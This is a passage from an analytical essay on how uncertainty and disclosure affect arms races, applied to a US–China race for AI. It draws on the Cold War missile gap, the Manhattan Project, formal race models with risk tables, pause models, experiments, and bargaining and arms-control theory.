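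McNamara reportedly gave a different reason in private. The journalist David Halberstam reported that Kennedy's advisers thought 450 Minuteman missiles would do the same job as the 950 McNamara was proposing. McNamara agreed, but told the president that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". If the story is right, domestic politics accounts for more than half of those missiles. Air Force leaders also pushed for more missiles. They had wanted as many as 3,000, and a service with a new missile in production is reluctant to stop at a few hundred. Jervis allows for this, saying that cooperation is especially hard if a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable in themselves.

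The three influences worked together, so it is hard to weigh each one exactly. Ignorance made the alarm of the late 1950s possible, and the Air Force and Kennedy's campaign amplified it. After September 1961, politics and the plans already under way probably mattered more than the remaining ignorance. The Soviet Union responded to the American build-up, and by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. To that extent the two countries behaved as Herz described, but the Soviet Union could clearly see the force it was responding to.

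### Fear of a German bomb

The first atomic bomb also began as a response to a suspected rival. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Britain, wrote a memorandum explaining how a small amount of uranium could make a bomb. They had no information that anyone else had thought of it, but the underlying physics was public, so they considered it "quite conceivable" that Germany was working on one too. They wrote that no shelter would protect people against such a bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. Their worst-case assumption was reasonable in 1940, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission little more than a year earlier.

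In June 1942 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, heard from the physicist Werner Heisenberg and others how long an atomic bomb would take. He concluded that it would come too late for the war, and Germany kept only a modest research programme. That same summer the US Army took charge of the American effort, which became the Manhattan Project. The Allies were thus expanding their programme while the German programme they feared was shrinking.

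In November 1944, an American scientific intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and seized the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's colleagues. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. German scientists had not even produced a chain reaction. Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer that the United States would now have no need to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

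Work on the Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left around the end of 1944 because Germany had no bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the project's supervisors had discussed a Japanese naval base as a possible first target as early as May 1943. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though Rotblat published this recollection only some forty years later. Officials also had to account for the money. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would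 investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

Ignorance therefore probably did more to start the project than to keep it going. Timing probably explains the difference. An accurate report in the summer of 1942 would have reached a government that had spent little and promised nothing. By the time of the 1944 report, more than 100,000 people were working on the bomb, and the government had a second enemy to use it against. Even the earlier report might not have stopped the project, but Einstein's regret suggests that some of those who had pressed for the bomb would have been less insistent.

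Both sides had reason to fear the other, but only the Allies assumed the worst. The German scientists knew as little about the Allied project as the Allies knew about theirs, but this did not make them hurry. They seem to have assumed that they were ahead, and the news of Hiroshima astonished them.

### Might the truth be more frightening?

Some scholars of international relations think that ambiguity is not what inflames rivalry between states. Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, hold that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, so they judge one another by power and each tries to get as much of it as it safely can. If offensive realists are right, knowing a strong rival's capabilities is worse than being unsure of them, because proof that the rival is ahead would force a government to act on what it might otherwise debate for years.

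The aftermath of the missile gap gives this objection some support. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced publicly that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. The announcement ended Khrushchev's bluff, and a year later he was secretly installing missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much to correct the nuclear balance, but few think the balance was irrelevant. Kreps lists Cuba among the crises that arose from the superpowers' deep uncertainty about each other between 1945 and 1962. Yet by October 1962 both governments knew who had more missiles, though they were still uncertain about what the other would tolerate.

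Baliga and Sjöström model a case in which ending doubt about weapons is bad for peace. A small state faces a great power and doesn't know whether it is greedy and would attack weakness or fearful and would attack strength. The setup resembles Hummel's model, in which a state has two kinds of enemy, but here there is only one great power. The small state can sometimes choose a weapons programme just large enough to deter the greedy type without alarming the fearful one. If the great power can see the programme's size but not its result, neither type attacks. If the result is public, the greedy type attacks when the programme has failed and the fearful type attacks when it has succeeded, so the small state may build a larger programme to deter the greedy type.

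Defensive realists, who think that most states want security more than power, reply that some capabilities are more threatening than others. Charles Glaser, a defensive realist, reviews Jervis's argument in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). If states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, a state that wants only security can choose defensive forces and let other states see them. Its openness is then also evidence of its motives, because a greedy state would find it harder to imitate. This reply depends on a distinction between offense and defense that AI mostly lacks. Aldria could show Corvia a system that finds weaknesses in computer networks, but Corvia could not tell from the system whether Aldria meant to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

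The offensive realists' objection also conflicts with the idea that doubt leads to worst-case planning. If Corvia really plans against the strongest rival that the evidence does not rule out, disclosure can only confirm what it had assumed or make Aldria look weaker, so the truth can hardly frighten Corvia more than doubt did. The truth is more frightening than doubt only to a government that was calm while in doubt, as Germany's was during the war.

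What kind of government Corvia has is a question of fact, and the answer may change. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung say they think many policymakers are likely to dismiss AI far beyond human ability as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence. They worry that this disbelief makes governments careless about losing control of AI, but they add that it may also make preventive war less likely. A convincing demonstration of such AI would end the disbelief and any restraint on war that came from it.

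### Who makes the argument about AI

Kreps applies Jervis to AI most directly. In her contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and that AI makes the two harder to tell apart because it has no equivalent of a missile count. Her unusual remedy is to shorten the period of doubt by developing AGI faster, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. She concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that discloses while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. She expects both states to see some benefit in avoiding a catastrophic mistake, and suggests that they proceed in small, verifiable steps.

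Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who writes in the same collection, thinks speed is the danger, because developers who are trying to be first cut corners on safety and security. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would make the period of uncertainty long. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, that period is already nearly over, and a great deal of safety work has to be done in the time left. The collection's editors think the choice between the two views depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely, a question they leave open.

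Rendall and his co-authors accept much of the worry about ignorance. Governments can count planes and missiles, they write, but not AI, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. Two sides may therefore reach different conclusions about which of them is stronger, and go to war because each expects to win. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. This danger differs from the one Herz described because it comes from misplaced confidence instead of fear. Rendall and his co-authors also name three risks of a race: that a rival overtakes the state that started it, that it leads to war, and that people lose control of the AI itself, which would hurt every country, including the winner.

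Rendall and his co-authors are much less convinced that the United States and China are already racing. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. But in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, as finding that the story of a Chinese race for dominance comes "almost entirely" from people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of them probably believe it, but others may be exaggerating, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

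A worst-case planner would answer that if China intended to race, it would hide this, so its public behaviour proves little. That is a fair point about the evidence, but American companies and officials may still be exaggerating the threat because they gain from it. If they are, better information about China will persuade them no more than satellite photographs persuaded the Air Force. It might still persuade Congress and the public, who pay for the American response.

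Rendall and his co-authors put more hope in cooperation that doesn't depend on knowing what capabilities the other side has. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors suggest doing the same with methods for keeping AI under control, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Such sharing would also signal that a state does not want a race. It would not show how strong the state was, but the two leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model don't need to know that.

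## How knowledge of rivals changes a race for a risky technology

The leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model decide only whether to build a weapon. The United States and China are already building AI, so they also have to decide how careful to be. Testing a system and fixing its faults takes time, and a developer that thinks a rival is close may skip some of that work.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a simple model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed ability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

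They were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when no team knows anybody's ability, even its own. This counts against the inflammation claim, which holds that ignorance causes the hurry. But their model has no element of luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck and found that, with enough of it, states that can see each other's progress are safer than states that know only their own.

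### Safety, luck and enmity

In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology:

1. Each state gets a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is *x* − *s*.
3. One state wins. The better performer is the likelier winner, but luck can give the race to the other.
4. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

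A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If the rival wins and its technology works, the state gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. When η is close to 0, the state cares little about who wins. When η = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the state as a disaster. If *P* is the state's chance of winning, its expected payoff is *P* times its own safety, plus (1 − *P*)(1 − η) times its rival's safety.

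A state whose performance is ahead of its rival's by *L* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*mL*)). The number *m*, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low while researchers are searching for an idea that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology.

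A larger capability spread, µ, makes it harder for a state to take the lead by cutting safety. Giving up all safety improves a state's performance by at most 1. If µ is 4, the two capabilities differ by 1.33 on average, so cutting safety seldom changes who is ahead. If µ is 0.5, either state can overtake a fully careful rival by cutting safety.

### What each state knows

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each knows its own but not its rival's. With public information, both know both. Their main graph uses µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, and their formulas then give roughly these chances of disaster:

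| Decisiveness *m* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| Total (no luck) | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, where the two risks cross on the graph. That number is specific to these values of µ and η.

Under public information, the danger comes from states with similar capabilities. Two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety of 2/(η*m*), or full safety if that is more than 1. With η = 0.9, they choose full safety for *m* up to about 2.2, but only 37 percent at *m* = 6 and 11 percent at *m* = 20. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot, so each state gains little by cutting corners.

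When one side is far ahead and both know it, the leader can be careful and still be likely to win. The laggard may still take big risks, because its own safety level matters to it only if it wins. But it seldom wins, so its risk-taking does little harm on average.

Under private information, a weak state also gives up safety, since it is unlikely to win any other way. A strong state gives up some safety too, because it doesn't know how weak its rival is. At low decisiveness, luck plays a large part and the weak state sometimes wins with a dangerous system, so private information remains fairly risky while public information is much safer.

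In this model, the race never becomes safer when states learn even their own capabilities. With total decisiveness, µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities all choose a safety of 0.8. If each learns its own capability, the weakest choose a safety near zero, and even the strongest possible state chooses only 0.76. Weak states that cut corners perform closer to the strong ones, so a strong state now has more to lose by being careful.

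This doesn't help governments much, because they cannot unlearn what they know. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the case of no information as a lower limit, since real states usually have some idea how to build a new technology. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard powerful AI would be to build.

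### When the better performer always wins

When decisiveness is total, Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same safety levels for the leader as Armstrong and colleagues. Under public information, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by η, capped at 1.

The rule follows from what the laggard could gain by overtaking. Suppose η is 0.9, the leader is ahead by 0.45, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets 0.1 with probability 0.5, or 0.05 on average. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.05, which would give it an average payoff of just under 0.05, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a safety level any higher than 0.5, the laggard would gain by overtaking.

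A gap of 0.09 allows the leader a safety of only 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90 percent. A gap of 0.45 lowers the risk to 50 percent, and a gap of 0.9 lowers it to zero. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With η = 0.5, a gap of 0.45 would allow a safety of 0.9, reducing the risk to 10 percent.

Those are the risks for two states that already know the gap between them. Before anyone knows it, the average risk depends on the spread of capabilities:

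| Capability spread µ (η = 0.9) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0 | 30% | 38% |
| 2.84 | 0 | 15% | 28% |
| 4 | 0 | 8% | 21% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues state that, in this limit, public information is riskier than private only if µ is greater than ((η + 1)³ + η²) / 3η, which is about 2.84 when η is 0.9. This seems to be a mistake, because it doesn't follow from the safety levels they derive. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a threshold of about 1.44, and at 2.84 public information is already almost twice as risky as private. The lower threshold also fits the graph, which is drawn for exactly that spread. Above *m* = 6 public information is riskier, and the difference then shrinks to almost nothing as luck disappears.

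The difference between private and public information grows with µ. Under private information, a disaster is likely only when the winner is weak, and because luck plays no part, the winner is weak only when both states are. Under public information, a small gap is enough, even between two strong states. As µ rises, the chance that both are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

When enmity (η) is lower, public information is safer than secrecy over a wider range of µ, the importance of capability. At η = 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.67. At η = 1, the two are equally risky while µ is 1 or less, and public information is riskier above that. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing where enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and more secrecy where either is high. They acknowledge that secrecy can also damage the trust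 states need to reduce enmity.

Adding competitors usually makes things worse. With µ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and no luck, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 20 to 68 percent under no information and from 49 to roughly 74 percent in the other two cases. This matters for AI because several American companies compete with each other as well as with China. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such companies and finds that, above a certain market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

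Both race models also assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, which may be too optimistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and puts less effort into safety. If the two states' safety counts equally, the risk of disaster under no information rises from 20 to 56 percent.

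### Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases:

| | Small gap to a capable leader | Large gap to a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme (low risk) | The missile race of the 1950s (high risk) |
| Public information | The space race (high risk) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

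The space race is their example of openness speeding up a close race. Before October 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but Washington underestimated Soviet progress, and President Dwight Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that month, Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed American satellite project, but its first attempt failed in December. The first American satellite went up in January 1958 on an Army rocket from a different programme.

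The timing fits the prediction that a laggard hurries when it learns that it is close behind. But Sputnik provides little evidence about safety, the subject of the model, because a failed satellite launch does not threaten every country. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race probably carried less risk than many other technology races.

Sputnik also belongs in two cells of the table, because its launch helped set off the alarm over the missile gap. So one demonstration can give rivals public information about a technology while also making them more anxious about what they still cannot see.

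Secrecy kept South Africa's nuclear programme from starting a race. The country pursued nuclear weapons from 1971, putting secrecy ahead of speed, and had assembled its first weapon by 1979 and five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious because South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and the US stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. But no rival started a weapons programme in response, and South Africa dismantled its weapons in 1990 and 1991.

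The paper wrongly calls the first of these weapons thermonuclear. South Africa built only fission bombs, of the simple gun type that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger fusion reaction.

The mistake matters because listing South Africa in the column for small gaps makes it look closer to the leading nuclear powers than it was. With six simple bombs, it was very far behind the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither superpower would have raced against South Africa even if it had known everything about the programme, and South Africa's neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up. Secrecy probably spared South Africa pressure and perhaps an attack, as opacity did for Israel, but we can't conclude from this case that secrecy discourages racing between two states that are nearly level.

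The treaty case has a similar weakness. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons, stay out because everyone can see how far behind they would be. But these countries may also have had no enemy that justified the expense. The missile race is a better example, since Americans who wrongly thought they were far behind did hurry, although politics also strongly influenced the size of the American force.

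### Doubt that anyone can win

A state can be unsure about the technology as well as about its rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier to sustain.

The model has two states, each of which can race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent risk that it loses control of the AI. Pausing removes this risk but slows the state down, though it can still win. A safe win is worth 1, as before, but losing control now brings a loss of *C*, which can be larger than the value of winning. In the two earlier models, a disaster is never worse than a rival's complete victory.

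Suppose the two states are level and neither gains anything if the other wins safely. With little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a state pauses alongside a pausing rival only if *C* is at least 1.6, and pauses while the rival races only if *C* is at least 8.9. Between those values, there is one equilibrium in which both states pause and another in which both race, and which one they reach depends on trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, so states will agree to pause at a much lower level of fear.

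The capability gap also affects whether a pause holds. With σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2, two equally capable states can keep a pause going if they trust each other. But if one is ahead by 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Equal capability is therefore less of a problem here than in the other race models, provided that both states fear losing control enough to prefer a joint pause.

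Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins, and σ only makes the winner depend more on luck. Their formula for winning is the one that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with σ equal to 1/*m*, where *m* is decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 means a decisiveness of 10 and σ = 0.2 a decisiveness of 5. The model therefore shows that low decisiveness makes a pause easier.

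Real doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would work differently. Suppose there is only a one in four chance that anyone can build it. If no one can, it makes no difference who raced, apart from the money spent. The expected gains and losses from racing both shrink to a quarter, so a state that preferred racing before still prefers it, unless the financial cost changes its decision. Doubt of this kind therefore helps a pause only by making racing a worse investment, which matters less to companies that can sell what they build along the way.

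The model leaves out doubt about the rival's position, since both states know exactly how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about this gap would also make a pause easier, citing the result of Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safer. But that result mostly concerns races without luck. In the version with luck, ignorance of the rival can be more dangerous than knowledge when decisiveness is low, which is also when a pause is easiest to sustain. The conjecture could still be right, since the models differ in other ways, but there is no strong reason to expect it.

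Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise *C*. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, such as the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less clear than they suggest.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are spending faster on AI while acknowledging that it could cause a catastrophe. Under the standard theory of investment, people should wait when a project is very uncertain. Tan explains the rush as a preemption game, in which each side's fear that the other will move first can outweigh its reason to wait.

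### People playing at races

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played companies racing to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 points, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one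 who had played it less often.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Neither of the two main predictions they had announced in advance held up. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

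The finding in the title comes from an unplanned analysis. In its fullest version, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, for example from a 50 to a 57 percent chance. This held only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. The result barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and misses it when the researchers leave out the player's first choice. In simpler versions the effect reverses, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. These results only weakly support the claim that falling behind makes people reckless.

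Players responded more clearly to their opponent's last choice. In the main analyses, players had roughly double the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round, which would raise a 50 percent chance to between 65 and 70 percent. In the type of analysis the researchers had specified beforehand, the odds rose by only about a third, and the increase just missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not prove that one choice caused the next.

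If the response is real, it may matter whether governments can see how careful their rivals are, as well as how advanced. A government that saw its rival taking precautions might take more of its own, but seeing carelessness could just as easily make it less careful.

The experiment cannot show whether a race is safer when rivals know less about each other, because every player could see their opponent's position, last choice and accumulated risk throughout. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas in the race models it hurts both sides. People earning small sums online may also not behave like governments.

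Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions that facilitators ran over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, although the agreements players reached were often hard to keep. The game is richer than the experiment, with espionage, negotiation and sudden crises. But its evidence is facilitators' observations, without a comparison group, and people who already worried about AI races wrote the rules that shaped players' choices.

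### How decisive is an AI race?

Openness helps in a race with plenty of luck and can hurt in a highly decisive one, so its effect depends on which kind of race AI is. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned governments not to give in to hype about rapid and certain progress, and noted that experts thought human-level AI was still decades away. This suggests that they thought the AI race was not very decisive. Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027 would leave much less time for luck to matter.

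Others think a lead of a few months could decide the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country months behind on AGI might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe could also make a small lead decisive, because the lead could grow very quickly once AI systems did the research.

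The success of DeepSeek's R1 is some evidence that the race is not very decisive, because it suggests that a lead in money and chips does not reliably become a lead in performance. But it also shows that the gap between the leading developers can be small, and that is when a decisive race is most dangerous.

People who call the AI race decisive often mean that winning would bring enormous power. The model counts that power as part of enmity, the loss a state suffers when its rival wins, and treats separately how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A race to build a slightly better fighter jet might be easy for the leader to win, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting because the loser would suffer so little. The danger is greatest when a small lead decides the race and the loser also suffers badly. Aschenbrenner believes both are true of AI. *Against racing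 to AGI* questions the second, casting doubt on whether winning would give a state a decisive advantage.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that no state can be confident of winning such a race, so all of them should be more interested in cooperation. This is a good argument against racing in the hope of an easy victory, but a state may be unsure of winning even if the race is highly decisive. Two evenly matched states each have an even chance of winning at any value of *m*, and at high *m* they cut their safety almost to nothing because even a small cut could decide the winner. Drexler's argument makes restraint more likely only if states also think that hurrying would do little to improve their chances.

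Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so no one could say how much an extra year's work would be worth. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, disclosing progress could calm a race in its early years and intensify it near the end.

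The model assumes that both states know how decisive the race is, but neither Washington nor Beijing knows this. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state may cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it doesn't believe so itself. An American official who says that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world therefore gives China a reason to hurry, whether or not the claim is true.

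## What verified disclosure can settle and what it gives away

A government that wants rivals to believe a claim about its AI could prove it instead of just asserting it. If proof were easy to provide, silence would look like weakness, as it did for Sobel's two countries once they could prove the size of their arsenals. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods when buyers don't. Economists call this process unravelling.

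### When silence looks like weakness

Suppose Aldria's AI is at one of five levels, numbered 1 to 5, and Corvia thinks each is equally likely. Aldria does better the higher Corvia thinks the level is, and it can prove the level at no cost. If Aldria never disclosed anything, Corvia would estimate the level at the average, 3.

If Aldria is at level 5, it gains by proving it. Corvia knows this, so it takes silence to mean level 4 or below and estimates a silent Aldria's level at the average, 2.5. Aldria then gains by disclosing at level 4 too. Corvia then takes silence to mean level 3 or below, with an average of 2, so Aldria also discloses at level 3 and, by the same reasoning, at level 2. Level 1 is the only level at which Aldria has no reason to offer proof, so Corvia can correctly infer level 1 from silence.

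If proving its level harms Aldria enough, the process stops partway. Suppose the harm is equal to losing 1.2 levels. At levels 4 and 5, Aldria still gains by disclosing, but at level 3 disclosure would leave it with 1.8. It does better to stay silent, as it would at levels 1 and 2, because Corvia then estimates its level at 2.

Corvia also has to know that Aldria can prove its level. If half of all states had no means of proof, Corvia would estimate a silent Aldria's level at about 2.6, and a state at level 1 or 2 could hide among those that could not prove theirs. AI is closer to this case than to the first, since many of the methods for checking claims about AI do not exist yet.

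Governments also break the condition that everyone wants to look strong. A state that fears sabotage or a preventive attack may want to look weak, so its silence could mean that it has very little capability or a great deal. Baliga and Sjöström's inspection game fails to unravel for the related reason that a state that suddenly showed its weapons would look dangerous.

### Why strong states keep secrets

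In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states often don't compare their strength when doing so could avoid a war. He answered that each state has a reason to mislead the other because it wants a better bargain, and that some advantages shrink once the enemy knows about them.

A bargaining example shows both effects. Aldria and Corvia dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. After subtracting this cost, a weak Aldria could expect to get 30 from a war and a strong Aldria 60. Corvia makes a single final offer, which is 30 if it knows that Aldria is weak and 60 if it knows that Aldria is strong.

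If Corvia doesn't know whether Aldria is strong or weak, it can offer 60, which Aldria will accept either way, and keep 40. Or it can offer 30, which leaves it 70 if Aldria is weak but only 20, after a war, if Aldria is strong. Offering 60 is better for Corvia when it thinks the chance of a strong Aldria is above 60 percent. A weak Aldria then gets twice what it would get if Corvia knew it was weak. Below 60 percent, Corvia offers 30 and a strong Aldria fights, although both sides would have preferred any settlement that gave Aldria between 60 and 80.

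A strong Aldria could prevent that war by proving its strength, but it has little reason to. Corvia would offer it 60, which Aldria expects from fighting anyway. If the proof also helped Corvia prepare a defence that cut Aldria's prospects from 60 to 50, Aldria would lose 10 by disclosing its strength. This assumes that Corvia makes the only offer. If Aldria could bargain for part of the 20 that peace saves, it would have some reason to prove its strength.

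In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argue that states would create this kind of doubt even if they began with no secrets. In their model, two states arm in secret, and each has a reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, even though that uncertainty creates a risk of war.

Governments sometimes reveal secret weapons. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), by Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses a formal model to examine when this makes sense in a crisis. A state that reveals a weapon too early lets its rival copy or counter it, but if it waits too long, it loses the chance to influence the rival.

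According to the model, a much stronger state can reveal a new weapon instead of sending ships and bombers, as long as the rival notices and understands what was revealed. Between near-equals, revealing a weapon can make a risk-taking rival more cautious, though this takes good intelligence about the rival's leaders. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can also use new weapons to repair its reputation, and Jensen expects Russia to do this because of its losses in Ukraine. The report's other examples are mostly imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so they illustrate the model but don't test it.

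Other researchers focus more on what the rival can do with the information. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it with something similar and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a partial glimpse of a weapon can lead a rival to spend money defending against something it only half understands.

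An AI system that breaks into computer networks is a poor candidate for disclosure, because demonstrating it can help a rival defend against it. If Aldria proves its system's skill by pointing out a weakness in Corvia's power grid, Corvia repairs the weakness. Aldria could instead demonstrate the system on a practice network. Corvia would then have no particular weakness to repair, but it would learn that such a system is possible and that it should look for weaknesses in its own networks. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked test results can steer competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

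### The transparency-security trade-off

The advantages of secrecy explain why a state hides a weapon it means to keep, but not why two states rarely agree to give up weapons that both would be better off without. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its economic output on armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reject the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect, but inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see other things.

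In their model, one state might arm and the other might respond by attacking or by arming too. An agreement requires inspections that catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable but don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Aldria gains 30 by cheating if Corvia misses it and loses 20 if Corvia catches it. Aldria keeps the agreement only if the chance of being caught is at least 60 percent. The agreement is worth 10 to Corvia, and Corvia will break it if exploiting what its inspectors have seen is worth more than that.

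| What Corvia may inspect | Chance of catching Aldria | Value to Corvia of what it sees, if sites are purely civilian | The same, if the military uses the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (spies only) | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Declared data centres, with notice | 50% | 3 | 8 |
| Any data centre, at short notice | 70% | 7 | 14 |
| Any site, at any time | 95% | 13 | 25 |

If the sites are civilian, inspecting any data centre at short notice meets both requirements. If the military uses them, no level of inspection meets both, and the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer the agreement. If Corvia's spies could catch 60 percent of violations on their own, the two sides could agree without inspections.

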